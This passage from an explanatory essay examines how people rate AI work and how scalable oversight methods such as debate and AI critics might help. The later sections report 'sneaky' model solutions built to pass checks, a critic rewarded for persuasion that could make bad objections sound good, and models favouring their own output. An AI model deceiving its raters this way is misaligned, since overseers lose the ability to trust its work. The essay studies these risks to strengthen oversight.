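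As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and many more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting the model reason in any form, then having it write a separate proof for people to check.

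The method also needs problems with known answers, at least in the form tested here, and seems to need a verifier of the right size. A verifier with a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one of equal size left the solutions hard to read. The contractors had less than a minute per solution and earned the same whether or not they were right, so patient, better-motivated raters might have done better with the messy solutions.

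Training on correct answers did little harm to raters' judgment in Wen's follow-up but a lot in Kirchner's first experiment. The different tasks and time limits could explain this, as could the fact that Kirchner's model kept training until its writing deteriorated badly. In both studies, however, raters with an unchanged time limit became less accurate because the outputs had changed. An accuracy figure from last year's model may therefore be far too optimistic for this year's, and an organiser should measure accuracy again with each major new version.

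### When checking takes too long

The research organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Checking such work can be very slow. The experts in *GDPval* took over an hour to compare pieces of work that had each taken a professional about seven hours. At the same ratio, comparing two attempts at a 27-hour task would take nearly four hours. In the earlier example, 100 rater hours were enough for 500 careful judgments at 12 minutes each, but here they would be enough for only about 26. If the trend continued for another year, the tasks would be ten times as long, and a single comparison would take a full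 working week.

The 27-hour figure is only a rough guide. It applies to tasks with checkable answers, where a program can often do much of the checking however long the work took. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's measurements and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the estimated lengths were less certain. If the human times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the true value of the 27-hour figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

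Many long tasks have no such automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, AI agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The failures aren't always visible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

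Checking a small sample of such work would miss most isolated mistakes. Splitting the work among several raters would finish it sooner but would not reduce the total hours.

### When only experts can judge

When neither extra time nor web access can make up for a rater's missing knowledge, the obvious step is to hire people who know the field.

Grading by people who know what good work looks like still works well in some places. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. The grading also revealed a difference between two models that are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's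 Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch could do this because the tasks came from its own work. A company that trains a model for thousands of occupations would need experts in each who could spend hours on every output. Some of the grades must also reflect the organisation's preferences about how to do the work. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may not agree on whether a real job was done well, even after it is finished.

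Hiring experts also assumes that the experts are more reliable than the model, which is no longer always true. For *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them. Several of these answers had at first been marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

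### When the gold label is wrong

A rater who had accepted one of those physics answers would have been right, but the verdict would have been a false positive under the original labels. Labeling errors like this are a minor problem when models are weak, but a serious one when models make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answer key.

According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test for language models, contain errors. Suppose the answer key to another test is wrong on the same share of questions. Suppose also that the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and that when both are wrong they give different answers.

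| Model's true accuracy | Answers that conflict with the key | Share of those that are actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 13% |
| 90% | 16% | 37% |
| 98% | 8% | 76% |

An answer that conflicts with the key is nearly always wrong when it comes from the weakest model, but right about three times out of four when it comes from the strongest. The share that are right, shown in the last column, is also the false positive rate that a perfect rater would appear to have, because that rater would accept every correct answer. An organiser who trusted the key might fire a perfect rater for seeming to accept 76% of the strongest model's wrong answers.

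Rechecking the disputed answers would remove most of these errors. Ideally, a new expert who doesn't know which solution came from the key would do this. But rechecking only disputed answers misses any mistake that the model and the key share, and it can only raise the model's score, so the organiser should also recheck a random sample of the undisputed answers.

On the hardest tasks, an expert's judgment may be no better than the model's answer, even after a careful recheck. If the best available people can't tell which answer is better with unlimited time, improving the conditions further won't produce a reliable label.

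### When to bring in AI help

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they can't judge alone. For example, a model can write a critique that points out possible faults, or two models can argue for opposite answers in a debate. Many of these methods depend on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Such help is more likely to be worth its risks when d′ has levelled off and raters with time, tools and relevant training still accept persuasive wrong answers. Another sign is a false positive rate that rises from one model version to the next under unchanged conditions, as it did in Wen's study. A third is that checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, since the organiser might as well pay someone to do it from scratch.

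*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between two answers to a question about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters that could read the story argued for opposite answers and supported them with quotations. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help.

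That is a large gain, although the 60% comes from people who had almost no information. The questions came from the same collection as Pang's, whose untimed readers were right 91.2% of the time with four options. So the debates seem to have given people much of the benefit of reading the story. Short human-written arguments did not help Parrish's judges, but those judges could already search the text.

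It's less clear that debate would work as well when the rater lacks skill. Kirchner and colleagues note that in experiments like Khan's, the debaters' advantage is private access to a text, whereas in their own maths task it is greater ability. Raters can understand a genuine quotation from a story fairly easily, but they may get nothing from a genuine equation if they can't follow the derivation around it.

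Suppose a rater has an hour to judge a long report. Working alone, the rater finds a serious error in 20% of flawed reports and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. An AI critic points out the error in 70% of flawed reports but raises a mistaken objection to 40% of sound ones. A rater who knows the subject accepts 90% of the valid objections and 25% of the mistaken ones. A rater who doesn't know the subject accepts half of both kinds.

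| | Rejects a flawed report | Rejects a sound report | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater alone | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Knowledgeable rater with critic | 70% | 15% | 1.59 |
| Rater without the knowledge, with critic | 48% | 24% | 0.66 |

The AI critic greatly helps a rater who could have recognised the error but didn't have time to find it. A rater without the expertise to recognise it also catches more errors with the critic, but only by becoming more suspicious of everything, and gets slightly worse at telling sound reports from flawed ones. On these assumptions, AI critiques help much more when the work is long than when the rater lacks expertise. That would change if the critic made fewer mistaken objections or explained its objections in terms the rater could check.

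### What could go wrong with the help

People who see an AI's verdict tend to follow it even when it is wrong, as Si's and Jain's raters did. An AI helper may also share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that criticises its own report may be too lenient, and a rater will probably take a mild critique as a sign that the report is good.

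AI help may also be weakest where raters need it most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests that required judgment. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models are much stronger at coding and maths, where a program can often check the answer anyway. A developer who tested an AI critic only on code might therefore overestimate how well it would judge a policy report.

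A critic that is rewarded for convincing people could learn to make bad objections sound good. The sneaky role in Kirchner's study similarly produced wrong solutions that were good at passing a check. In a pilot, ten contractors who had one minute per solution caught fewer of these wrong solutions in later rounds. The researchers consider the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

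### Better conditions as a test of AI help

Improving ordinary rating conditions is arguably worthwhile even if AI assistance will eventually be necessary, because good conditions are needed to test whether the assistance works. A test needs gold labels, and the most trustworthy ones usually come from experts with plenty of time and good tools.

An AI critic also needs to be compared with better rating conditions. Suppose hurried raters are right 60% of the time alone and 75% with an AI critic, while raters with more time and a search tool are right 80% of the time alone and 78% with the critic. A company that tested only the hurried raters would adopt the critic and not learn that more time and a search tool work better. Similarly, the AI's full analysis became harmful to Jain's raters once they were good at searching for themselves.

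The choice of test items matters just as much, because an AI critic that finds only obvious mistakes saves time without catching anything a careful rater would have missed. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested few kinds of AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors, and call for more tests. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training AI critics on sneaky solutions, which are meant to be wrong but convincing. The same solutions could serve as hard test items for people, since the researchers know which ones are wrong.

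Tests like these can include only questions that someone has already answered. A developer can check whether a critic helps undergraduates judge chemistry that professors understand, and hope that it will also help professors judge chemistry that nobody understands yet. This hope is more reasonable if the critic still helps as the work gets further beyond the rater's knowledge. If it helps undergraduates with first-year problems, helps less with third-year ones and does harm with research problems, it probably won't help the professors.
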